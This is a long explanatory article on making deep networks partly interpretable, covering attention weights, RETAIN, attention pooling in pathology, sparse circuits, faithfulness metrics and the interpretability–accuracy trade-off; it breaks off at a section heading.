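# Making deep networks partly interpretable with attention and sparse layers

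## The idea, and how faithfulness and accuracy cost are measured

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers used in those steps, adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs on many examples come close to the right answers. These numbers are called parameters, or weights, and a large language model has billions of them. A hospital that uses such a network to sort chest X-rays can check how often it is right, but usually cannot tell what in the picture led to a given result.

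Since about 2014, researchers have tried to make deep networks partly interpretable by building one part so that a person can read it and leaving most of the network unchanged. Proponents often say that this does not reduce accuracy. An evaluation should check both whether the readable part drives the output and how much accuracy, if any, the network loses.

### Layers, representations and readouts

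A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple function to each sum (often replacing negative results with zero) and passes the new list to the next layer. The new list is the layer's representation of the input, and the units that produce its entries are called neurons. The representation is learned because training, not an engineer, determines what each number responds to. In an image network, one neuron may give a high value for fur, while another may give a high value for fur, car wheels and certain lettering. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things like this is polysemantic, perhaps because networks store more features than they have neurons (the superposition hypothesis).

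The last layer of a classifier is usually a linear readout, which computes one raw score, or logit, for each possible answer:

logit = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here the h's are the previous layer's outputs, the w's are weights, and b is a constant. A final step converts the logits into probabilities. The formula is simple, and with three terms anyone could check it by hand. But in an ordinary network n may be 2,048, and nobody knows what most of the h's stand for.

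### An opaque encoder and an inspectable layer

Most of the designs attack that trouble in the same way. An ordinary deep network, the opaque encoder, does the heavy work of turning pixels or words into useful numbers. It feeds an inspectable layer, whose values or connections a person can read. An invented animal classifier might look like this:

```
photograph
   → opaque encoder (dozens of layers, millions of weights)
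   → inspectable layer: fur 0.9 | pointed ears 0.8 | feathers 0.0
   → linear readout:    2.0 × fur + 1.5 × ears − 3.0 × feathers
   → logit for "fox":   1.8 + 1.2 − 0.0 = 3.0
```

A reader can follow every computation from the inspectable layer onward. They can see that fur contributed 1.8 of the 3.0 points, and can work out what the logit would be with the ears at zero. They can't follow the computation before that layer. The diagram doesn't show why the encoder set fur to 0.9, or whether that number tracks fur rather than, say, the snowy backgrounds against which people photograph furry animals.

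*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a real network of this type, which Chen, Li and colleagues built to recognise birds. They added a layer at the end of a deep image network that, during training, picks out parts of training pictures as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. For a new photograph, it computes how similar each part is to each prototype, and the prediction is a weighted sum of those similarities. Rudin stresses that this explanation is the model's actual computation, not an account fitted afterwards. That is true of the weighted sum, but a deep network still produces the similarity scores, and why a particular patch of feathers scored high is as hard to explain as before.

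The inspectable part can also be a set of attention weights in the middle of the network, or it can span a whole transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) in which most connections are zero. In either case, the output must pass through it. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, make this their criterion, requiring the readable components to lie on the critical computation path so that changing them directly changes the output. They also include hybrids in which some information bypasses the readable part through a side channel, which makes the explanation less complete. If the encoder above also sent 1.5 points straight to the fox logit, the three named terms would still be correct but would account for only two-thirds of the score.

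### Faithful or merely plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that earlier work had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with no explanation.

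Asking users does not establish whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this system because the nicer-looking highlights coincide with correct answers, yet none of the highlights would truthfully explain the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all. A person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

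Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same rule to networks designed to be readable. Rudin holds that inherently interpretable models supply explanations faithful to what they compute, but Jacovi and Goldberg answer that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. Both views are partly right for encoder-plus-readout designs. The readout's arithmetic is faithful by construction, but labeling one of its inputs "fur" is a hypothesis about the encoder and can be wrong. Because an explanation simplifies, it will fail on some inputs, so Jacovi and Goldberg would have researchers measure how often and where it fails rather than judge it simply faithful or unfaithful.

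### Deleting, keeping and predicting

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by ablation, in which they remove part of the input or of the network's activity, or replace it with an average value, and see how the output changes. Removing the parts that an explanation lists as important should change the output a good deal if those parts are necessary, and keeping only those parts should give nearly the same output if they are sufficient.

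DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, turned both ideas into formulas. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives its predicted answer on text x, and r the words that the explanation selects. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model calls a film review positive with probability 0.90. Removing five selected words lowers the probability to 0.35, while keeping only those five lowers it to 0.85. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.55 (higher is better), and sufficiency is the second, 0.05 (lower is better).

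Such scores mean little without a control, since deleting almost any words does some harm to the prediction. On real film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found a comprehensiveness of 0.058 for words ranked at random, 0.129 for words ranked by attention weights, and 0.187 for words ranked by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's outputs on altered copies of the text. Attention weights agreed better than LIME with the passages that human annotators had marked, so on this dataset they were more plausible but less faithful.

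Researchers run the same tests inside networks, on circuits: small sets of parts and connections said to perform a particular task. The vocabulary shifts here and can mislead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for what is really a sufficiency score. Its authors set everything outside the circuit to its average activity and compute

(score of circuit − score with everything ablated) ÷ (score of full model − score with everything ablated)

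which is 1 for a perfect circuit. Necessity goes by the name "completeness". A circuit containing the whole network would pass both tests, so *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds minimality, the share of all connections that the circuit uses.

Ablation has two weaknesses that matter for the later evidence. First, the score depends on what replaces the deleted activity. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports systematically lower scores for one well-known circuit when the replacement came from other inputs instead of an average. Second, a circuit may pass the test without being specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared deleting each circuit with deleting a random set of the same size and make-up, across five language models and six tasks. For circuits made of whole attention heads and layer blocks, deleting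 the circuit usually did more damage than deleting the random set. But with one of their two methods for finding circuits, deleting a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than deleting another task's circuit. Those parts were necessary for the task but largely not specific to it. With circuits of single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points, though few of the same neurons recurred from one example to the next.

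A harder test is to predict the effect of a change before making it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) traced how a small model trained on Python code determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. They concluded that the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. If so, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model wrongly close a nested list with a single bracket. Both the full network and the extracted circuit made this mistake. This is better evidence than a deletion score because the researchers used their explanation to predict a specific mistake before observing it.

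### Must interpretability cost accuracy?

Rudin's essay is the standard source for the view that accuracy and interpretability do not necessarily conflict. Her best evidence comes from structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms came within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, and larger gains came from reading the model to find and fix faults in the data. In Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score built on more than 130 factors.

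Rudin also gives a reason to expect this. With finite data, many different models are often about equally accurate, and she calls this collection the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. She acknowledges that interpretable models take expertise to design and that finding the best one can be very hard computationally. For vision she makes a more modest claim, that the bird networks were "approximately as accurate" as the networks they came from.

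On the other side stands a piece of elementary mathematics. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a constraint. Let H be all the models a learner might choose and H_I the interpretable ones among them. Since H_I lies inside H,

lowest error in H ≤ lowest error in H_I

The constraint therefore cannot improve the best available model. But learners seldom find that model. They overfit the training data, and a smaller set of candidate models limits this overfitting. The net change in error is the sum of the two effects, so the constraint may hurt, help or do nothing. With abundant data, the benefit from reduced overfitting shrinks but the loss from the constraint remains. If the reasoning carries over, this is unpromising for language models, which have enormous training sets. The paper also identifies a computational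 obstacle. For one family of short logical rules, finding a good readable rule is intractable under standard assumptions, while a longer, less readable equivalent is easy to learn.

The two positions are logically compatible. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) says that a trade-off arises when no interpretable model lies within the set of accurate ones. How often that happens is an empirical question, and recent answers vary. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an interpretable additive model. This is a small loss on the kind of problem where Rudin expects none. In particle physics, Guest, Cranmer and Whiteson wrote that "generically we should anticipate a trade-off", as *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts.

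The claim that interpretability does not reduce accuracy is easier to believe for partial designs, because they keep most of the network as a black box. An encoder with a readable last layer constrains only a small part of the deep network and retains nearly everything that made it accurate. Designs that constrain more of the network will probably lose more accuracy.

### Four meanings of "no loss of performance"

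Any claim that a readable network performs as well as an ordinary one depends on the choice of baseline, and at least four choices are reasonable. The ordinary network can match the readable one in number of parameters, number of non-zero parameters, training compute (the total arithmetic used in training) or final loss (the average penalty for poor predictions).

A hypothetical sparse language model has 1 billion parameters, of which 990 million are fixed at zero. Its designers trained it on three times the usual amount of text, and ordinary chips still multiply by the zeros, so training used 30 units of compute. Its loss is 2.50. The comparison models are dense, meaning almost all their weights are non-zero.

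| Dense model matched on | Parameters | Compute | Loss | Verdict on the sparse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1,000 million | 10 | 2.20 | Worse by 0.30 |
| Non-zero parameters | 10 million | 0.1 | 2.80 | Better by 0.30 |
| Training compute | 1,000 million | 30 | 2.10 | Worse by 0.40 |
| Final loss | 100 million | 1 | 2.50 | Equal, at 30 times the compute |

Its designers could truthfully announce an improvement, a tie or a clear loss.

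Real comparisons also flip depending on which parameters are counted. In *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, Wael (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word fragment through only some of its sub-networks, for efficiency rather than interpretability. This sparse model reached a loss of 1.579. That was better than the 1.655 of a dense model with as many parameters as the sparse model uses at each step, but worse than the 1.561 of a dense model with as many parameters as the sparse model stores.

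Comparing sparse and dense networks with the same number of non-zero parameters especially favors the sparse ones. *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (2023) estimates that an image model with three-quarters of its weights at zero and N non-zero weights performs like a dense model with about 2.17N weights. It therefore easily beats a dense model with N weights, but a dense model with 4N weights, the sparse model's total including zeros, would do better still.

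The right baseline depends on the question. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) notes that papers on scaling usually match compute because they ask whether sparsity improves quality for a given amount of compute. It matches total parameters instead, because matching compute would remove the bottleneck it studies. Theoretical compute also differs from actual running time and monetary cost. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) note that scattered zeros can cut theoretical arithmetic by orders of magnitude without an equal gain in speed, since current chips spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory.

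In the bracket-counting work, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues compared sparse and dense models of similar loss and found that the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. But they estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute, in training and in use, than dense models of comparable ability.

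## Attention layers read as explanations (2014 to 2018)

Attention was the first of these designs to spread widely. Researchers added it to translation networks in 2014 because it improved the translations, and weights that a person could read were a by-product. The hope that networks might be made interpretable without losing accuracy largely began with this work.

### Scores, softmax and a weighted average

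Neural translation systems of the time used two recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each item. To translate English into French, the first network, the encoder, processed the English sentence, and the second, the decoder, produced the French from the encoder's final state. Long sentences contained more information than that state could hold. One such system translated "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital" as "en fonction de son état de santé", which means "based on his state of health".

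Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one encoder state for every English word, which they call an annotation, and gave the decoder a fresh mixture of annotations for each French word. Suppose the decoder is about to write the i-th French word and its current state is sᵢ₋₁. A small network a, which training adjusts along with everything else, compares that state with the annotation hⱼ of each English word and produces a score:

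eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

A function called softmax converts the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

The decoder then receives the weighted average of the annotations:

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ

Suppose the decoder is translating "European Economic Area" and is about to write "zone", with invented scores of 0, 1 and 2 for the three English words. The exponentials of the scores are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the annotation at "Area" makes up two-thirds of the mixture. Softmax never returns zero, so every word contributes a little, and raising one score lowers the weight of every other word.

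Attention raised the score for translating English news into French from 17.82 to 26.75 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. The models with and without attention both trained for about 110 hours on the same type of graphics chip, but the attention model has more parameters. After longer training, the attention model scored 36.15 on sentences without unknown words, slightly above Moses, the standard non-neural system, which scored 35.63.

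The weights form a grid, with a row for each French word and a column for each English word. As the network produced "zone économique européenne", the heaviest weight moved from "Area" back to "Economic" and then to "European", because French reverses the word order. For the "l'" of "l'homme", the weight fell on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun. Bahdanau and colleagues printed four grids, three for randomly selected sentences of 10 to 20 words, and judged that the weights agreed well with intuition.

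The encoder reads the sentence in both directions, so each annotation carries information about the whole sentence, with most emphasis on the words nearby. A weight of 0.67 at "Area" therefore applies to a blend of words and does not establish that "zone" came from "Area".

Later measurements showed that this could matter. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) compared attention with reference alignments for 508 English–German sentence pairs and reported error rates of 0.34 to 0.39, close to the 0.32 of a program built for alignment. Combining several models improved the translations but did not align words better than the best single model. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) checked how often the most heavily weighted word matched the choice of another alignment program. It matched 72.5% to 78.0% of the time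 for five translation directions, but only 14.9% for German to English. In the example sentence they print, all the weights appear to be one word away from the expected position, yet the system translated well.

Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation. The blending of information across annotations suggests one. If the neighbouring annotation carries enough information about a word, training would do little to favour the correct position. The weights would then accurately show which positions the network used but mislead readers about which words it used. Comparing the weights with an alignment program's output cannot show whether this explanation is right, because the program models how two sentences correspond, not how the network computed its output.

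### RETAIN: attention over a medical record

In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed a network that avoids the blending. It takes a patient's medical record, a sequence of visits that each contain codes for diagnoses, medications and procedures, and predicts whether the patient will develop heart failure. The recurrent networks in RETAIN produce only the weights. The content of each visit enters the average as a plain sum, unaffected by the other visits.

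1. It gives every code k a learned vector uₖ and adds up the vectors of the codes in visit j to get the visit's vector vⱼ.
2. One recurrent network runs over the visits from the latest to the earliest and scores each of them. Softmax turns the scores into one attention weight αⱼ per visit.
3. A second recurrent network, running in the same order, produces a list βⱼ for each visit, with one number between −1 and 1 for each coordinate of the visit's vector.
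4. The network multiplies each visit's vector by βⱼ, coordinate by coordinate (written ⊙), and by αⱼ, and adds up the results: c = Σⱼ αⱼ(βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ).
5. A linear readout computes the logit w·c + b, which gives the predicted risk.

Choi and colleagues chose reverse order partly to imitate a doctor, who starts from the present and works back. Reverse order also lets a new visit change the scores of all the old ones. In forward order, the first visit would get the same score at every later prediction, however the patient's history developed.

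Everything after the weights is addition and multiplication, so the logit splits exactly into one term per code:

ω(code k in visit j) = αⱼ × w·(βⱼ ⊙ uₖ)

logit = b + the sum of all the ω's

Choi and colleagues point out that the visit weight αⱼ alone shows which visit mattered but not why. It also does not show the direction of the effect, because βⱼ can be negative, so the same code can raise the risk in one visit and lower it in another.

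As an example, suppose a patient has two visits, and let w = (2, −1) and b = −4.7. The first visit has α = 0.2 and β = (0.5, 0.5), and the second has α = 0.8 and β = (0.8, 0.5). The code for heart valve disease has the vector u = (2.0, 0.4), so in the second visit w·(β ⊙ u) = 2 × 0.8 × 2.0 − 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 3.0, and the code contributes 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.4. Skin disorder has the vector (1.0, 1.0), and cardiac dysrhythmia, an irregular heartbeat, has (1.0, 0.2).

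| Code | Visit | α | w·(β ⊙ u) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disorder | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Heart valve disease | 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Cardiac dysrhythmia | 2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The contributions sum to 3.7, so the logit is 3.7 − 4.7 = −1.0 and the predicted risk is 27%. The table is an exact breakdown of this one prediction.

A doctor would probably want to use it differently, to ask how high the risk would be without the dysrhythmia. Subtracting 1.2 gives a logit of −2.2 and a risk of 10%. That answer is right only if the attention weights stay where they were, and they won't, because the recurrent networks compute them from the record. Suppose that without the dysrhythmia the second visit looks less remarkable and the two visits now get α = 0.5 each, with the β's unchanged. Skin disorder then contributes 0.25 and valve disease 1.5. The logit is −2.95 and the risk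 is 5%. In general,

change in logit = −ω(removed code) + Σ (new ω − old ω) over the remaining codes

which here is −1.2 + 0.15 − 0.9 = −1.95. The formula for ω covers the first term. The sum depends on two recurrent networks that nobody can read.

Both recurrent networks start at the latest visit, so removing a code there can change every α and every β. Removing a code from the oldest visit doesn't change the β's of later visits, but softmax still rescales all the α's. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they derive ω while holding the weights "fixed as the attention of doctors", and they say the design delegates much of the responsibility for the prediction to the process that generates the weights. In effect, RETAIN uses the opaque encoder to produce the weights of the average instead of the content being averaged.

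A case study by Choi and colleagues shows the effect. For one patient who went on to develop heart failure, RETAIN predicted a 24.7% risk, with small contributions from old skin complaints and large ones from recent heart diagnoses. The researchers then added two heart-rhythm drugs to the record. The drugs made negative contributions, the contributions of valve disease and dysrhythmia in the last visit shrank although those codes were unchanged, and the predicted risk fell to 21.7%. Reversing the order of the visits in the original record lowered the predicted risk from 24.7% to 9.0%. Choi and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that RETAIN uses the order of events. It also means that a code's contribution depends on the whole record and is not a stable property of the code. Their suggestion that proper medication can help reduce the patient's risk doesn't follow, because changing a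 predictive model's input doesn't show how a drug affects the heart.

The evidence for RETAIN's accuracy is strong, though the main result comes from a smaller dataset than the headline one of 263,683 patients and 14 million visits. The heart failure experiment used 3,884 patients who were later diagnosed and 28,903 matched controls, with codes from the 18 months before the diagnosis date. RETAIN reached an AUC of 0.8705 and an ordinary two-layer recurrent network reached 0.8706, each with a standard deviation of about 0.008. Logistic regression on code counts, the traditional interpretable choice, reached 0.7900. RETAIN took roughly three times as long to train because it needed about 30 passes through the data, compared with 10 for the recurrent network, but at 11 seconds a pass this hardly mattered.

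On a second task, predicting the diagnoses at a patient's next visit, RETAIN did slightly worse than the ordinary recurrent network. Its top five guesses included 54.25% of the true diagnoses, compared with 55.18% for the ordinary network. With ten guesses, the figures were 67.74% and 69.09%. Overall, RETAIN scored between zero and about one percentage point lower than an ordinary recurrent network, and it beat the older readable model by far more than that.

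### Attention as a way to pool image patches

In medical imaging, a pathologist may have labelled a picture of tissue "malignant" without marking where the tumour is. Training on such data is called multiple-instance learning. Each picture is a bag of small patches (the instances), and only the bag has a label. In the standard version, a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is. The network has to combine any number of patches into one answer, a step called pooling. Networks usually did this by taking the maximum or the mean.

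Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, replaced these fixed rules with a learned weighted average. An encoder turns each patch into a vector hₖ, and the pooling layer computes

z = Σₖ aₖhₖ, with aₖ = exp(w·tanh(Vhₖ)) ÷ Σⱼ exp(w·tanh(Vhⱼ))

where w and V are learned and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Since tanh is almost a straight line near zero, which might limit what the layer can learn, they also tried a gated version that multiplies tanh(Vhₖ) by a second learned term between 0 and 1. They compared both with four fixed rules, which pool either a separate score for each patch or the patch vectors themselves. The figures are AUCs. In the digits task, a bag of handwritten digits is positive if it contains a 9, and the column shows the result with only 50 training bags of about 50 digits each.

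| Pooling | Digits | Breast cancer | Colon cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of patch scores | 0.576 | 0.612 | 0.914 |
| Mean of patch scores | 0.737 | 0.719 | 0.866 |
| Maximum of vectors | 0.872 | 0.650 | 0.918 |
| Mean of vectors | 0.841 | 0.796 | 0.940 |
| Attention | 0.967 | 0.775 | 0.968 |
| Gated attention | 0.920 | 0.799 | 0.968 |

Attention helped most when data were scarce. With 500 bags of digits, nearly all the methods scored within a few thousandths of one another. On five older benchmarks with ready-made features, attention was about level with the best existing methods. The breast-cancer result is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Plain averaging of the vectors practically tied with gated attention and beat the ungated version, and with only 58 images in the dataset, the differences are within the noise. Gated attention had a clearer advantage in recall, the share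 of malignant images caught, with 0.731 against 0.654 for plain averaging. The readable layer did not reduce accuracy in these tests, and the baseline is fair because the rest of the network stayed nearly the same.

To show that the weights were also informative, Ilse and colleagues multiplied each patch by its weight and compared the resulting heatmap by eye with the known positions of epithelial cells, where colon cancer starts. They reported a substantial match. They cautiously called each weight a "proxy" for the score that a patch-by-patch classifier would give.

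In these image networks, a single linear readout follows the pooling, so each patch has a readout score rₖ, the value it would add to the logit if it were the only patch. The logit is b + Σₖ aₖrₖ, where aₖ is the patch's attention weight and b is the bias. A heatmap of the attention weights leaves out the readout scores, so it can highlight a patch whose negative score makes it evidence against cancer. *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification* (2024) proposed scoring each patch's contribution for related reasons.

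In one respect this design is easier to read than RETAIN. The encoder handles every patch separately, so deleting patch k only rescales the other weights, and the effect on the logit has an exact formula:

change in logit = aₖ(L − rₖ) ÷ (1 − aₖ)

If a patch has half the attention weight and a score of 5 while the others average −1, the logit L is 2, and deleting the patch lowers it by 3. But if every patch on the slide shows the same tumour and has the same score, deleting any one of them does not change the logit, however bright that patch is on the heatmap.

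Pathologists' data suited the method unusually well. A digital slide can contain billions of pixels and be cut into up to hundreds of thousands of patches, and experts need a long time to outline tumours by hand. Lu, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images*, argue that maximum pooling wastes such data because the network learns from only one patch per slide at each training step. Their system, CLAM, first runs every patch through a pretrained image network and stores the resulting vectors, which shrinks the data nearly 200-fold. It then trains attention pooling on those vectors within hours on a consumer-grade workstation.

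CLAM trained on a few hundred to about 1,600 slides per task and reached AUCs of 0.991 for kidney cancer types, 0.956 for lung cancer types and 0.953 for breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. When trained on a quarter of the data, it beat maximum pooling by an average of 30.1% on lymph-node slides from another hospital. Attention does not account for all of this performance, because CLAM also trains the network to separate the most and least attended patches into clusters.

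Heatmaps were part of the method's appeal, and *Advances in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Analysis* (2024) credits the interpretability of key patches with drawing the field to it. The bright regions in CLAM's heatmaps generally matched a pathologist's tumour outlines, though the network was not given any such outlines in training. Lu and colleagues warn against treating the maps as exact outlines, since the scores are only relative. The maps also show percentiles, so a slide with almost equal weights everywhere would still show the full range of colours. Attention pooling remains a leading approach, but Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *ASMIL*, found that the weights in four such methods kept shifting from one training pass to the next.

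### The state of belief in 2018

By 2018 many researchers assumed that attention weights explain a network. Li and colleagues wrote in 2016 that "attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", a line that *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) quotes as the common view. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015) used maps of attention over photographs to visualise what a captioning network "sees". *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, mentions more interpretable models as a possible "side benefit". *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction* (2018) describes RETAIN as state of the art and its interpretations as useful, and *RetainVis* (2018) built an interactive tool around RETAIN's contribution scores.

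Proper comparisons supported the part of this belief about accuracy, but the part about explanation rested mostly on pictures that looked right, which are evidence of what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. Bahdanau, Choi, Ilse and their co-authors did not test whether deleting the most heavily weighted inputs did more damage than deleting random ones. RETAIN's altered records came closest to such a test, but they concerned a single patient, and nobody had predicted the size of the change beforehand. Nobody knew whether a second training run on the same data would produce the same attention weights. These papers also hadn't checked whether a trained network could give the same answer with its attention weight on quite different inputs. *Attention is not Explanation* soon reported that it could.

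## Tests of whether attention weights explain predictions (2019 onward)

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, words with high weights should also look important by other measures, and moving the weights to other words should change the output. They tested both conditions on networks that combine a recurrent encoder and attention layer like Bahdanau's with a simple readout. They used film reviews, tweets, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, as well as question-answering tasks and tasks where the network judges whether one sentence follows from another.

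### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace measured a word's importance in two ways. The leave-one-out score is the change in the output when the word is removed. The gradient score is the rate at which the output changes in response to a small change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. They ranked the words by each score and used Kendall's τ to compare each ranking with the ranking by attention weight. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

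On long film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the two rankings agreed on about 68% of word pairs. Across all tasks, τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out scores. With a simple encoder that processes each word separately, τ for gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. That encoder classified texts about as well as the recurrent one but was much worse at answering questions.

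A low τ is weak evidence on its own, because most words in a long review hardly matter and their order is largely noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but reply that gradients and leave-one-out scores face the same noise and still agree with each other better, by more than 0.2 on average. The choice of statistic also makes a large difference. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) used Pearson correlation, which depends less on the order of tiny weights. For a similar network, they found a correlation with gradients of 0.80 on the same film reviews, but only 0.19 on pairs of questions. *Order in the Court* (2021) adds that established explanation methods also disagree with one another, so disagreeing with one of them does not prove attention wrong.

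### Different weights, same output

In the second set of tests, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states of a trained network fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. These tests do not need another measure of importance. In one negative film review, the network attended strongly to "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006. The median change was also small for many other texts, including some where a single word had held much of the weight.

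Jain and Wallace then searched for the most different weights that would leave the output almost unchanged. For classification, the problem was

maximise JS(α′, α) subject to |ŷ(α′) − ŷ(α)| ≤ 0.01

where α is the network's own set of weights, α′ the alternative and ŷ the predicted probability. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of weights are and runs from 0 to about 0.69, when they have no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights close to the maximum. In the film review, it moved the weight from "waste" to "was" and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

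The main exception was the task of recognising diabetes from discharge summaries. When the network had predicted diabetes, moving the weights usually did change the output. Jain and Wallace suggest that these predictions depend on a few telling words.

The debate that followed has rested mainly on experiments, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out, but a little algebra explains how the same output can come from different weights. Suppose two positions have the same hidden state h. Then

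0.9h + 0.1h = h = 0.1h + 0.9h

The heatmap reverses, but the readout receives exactly the same vector.

The prediction can stay the same under different attention weights even when the hidden states differ. With a linear readout, each position j has a readout score rⱼ, as in the pathology networks, and changing the weights changes the logit by Σⱼ(α′ⱼ − αⱼ)rⱼ. Take three positions with scores of 3, 1 and −1. Weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give a weighted average of 1, although they highlight different words. In a two-class network, the search has to preserve only this one number, and it can adjust 179 weights for an average film review in these tests. The tolerance adds more freedom. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a logit of −4.6, and any logit below about −3.9 stays within the allowed range, so the tolerance sets no limit on how extreme the search can make a confident negative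 prediction.

Recurrent encoders make attention weights even harder to interpret because each hidden state can carry information about the whole text, as in Bahdanau's translation network. The evidence from the word "waste" need not stay at that word's position.

Mohankumar and colleagues measured the resulting similarity with a quantity called conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all of them:

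conicity = (1/m) Σⱼ cos(hⱼ, mean of the h's)

Conicity equals 1 when all the states point in the same direction. For LSTMs, the usual type of recurrent network, conicity was between 0.43 and 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions. The attention weights over these states were often implausible too. On Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the text but received 28.6% of the attention.

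### Deleting the most attended parts

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They checked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, ignoring the encoder's earlier processing of the words. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and checked whether the network's decision changed. The tasks were sorting questions by topic and predicting the star ratings of reviews, with five or ten possible answers.

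Some of their networks compute attention over whole sentences at the last step. In these networks, deleting the most heavily weighted sentence usually had more effect than deleting a random one. But for 84% to 90% of documents, neither deletion changed the decision, even though the attention layer typically covered ten or fewer sentences. Repetition explains part of this. If several sentences of a question mention sport, the network can still identify the topic after one is deleted.

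Serrano and Smith deleted items one at a time until the decision changed. They compared four orders: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and by the product of the weight and the gradient. The attention order needed fewer deletions than the random order, but the gradient order often needed far fewer still. For each of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision first on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did.

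The algebra above suggests why. For a linear readout, the gradient of a logit with respect to αⱼ is the readout score rⱼ, so ranking by gradient uses exactly the information that a heatmap of attention weights leaves out. Deleting by weight alone can remove a sentence that is evidence against the network's decision, which strengthens that decision.

The encoder affected the results as much as the ranking did. Decisions changed much sooner with encoders that mix each word only with its close neighbours than with recurrent ones. They changed sooner still with no encoder, and attention weights then generally ranked importance about as well as gradients or better. But in networks with a single attention layer over all the words, removing the recurrent encoder lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 72.3% on question topics, from 49.1% to 45.4% on film ratings, from 56.6% to 50.2% on Amazon ratings and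 from 62.3% to 58.2% on Yelp ratings.

### An explanation, not the explanation

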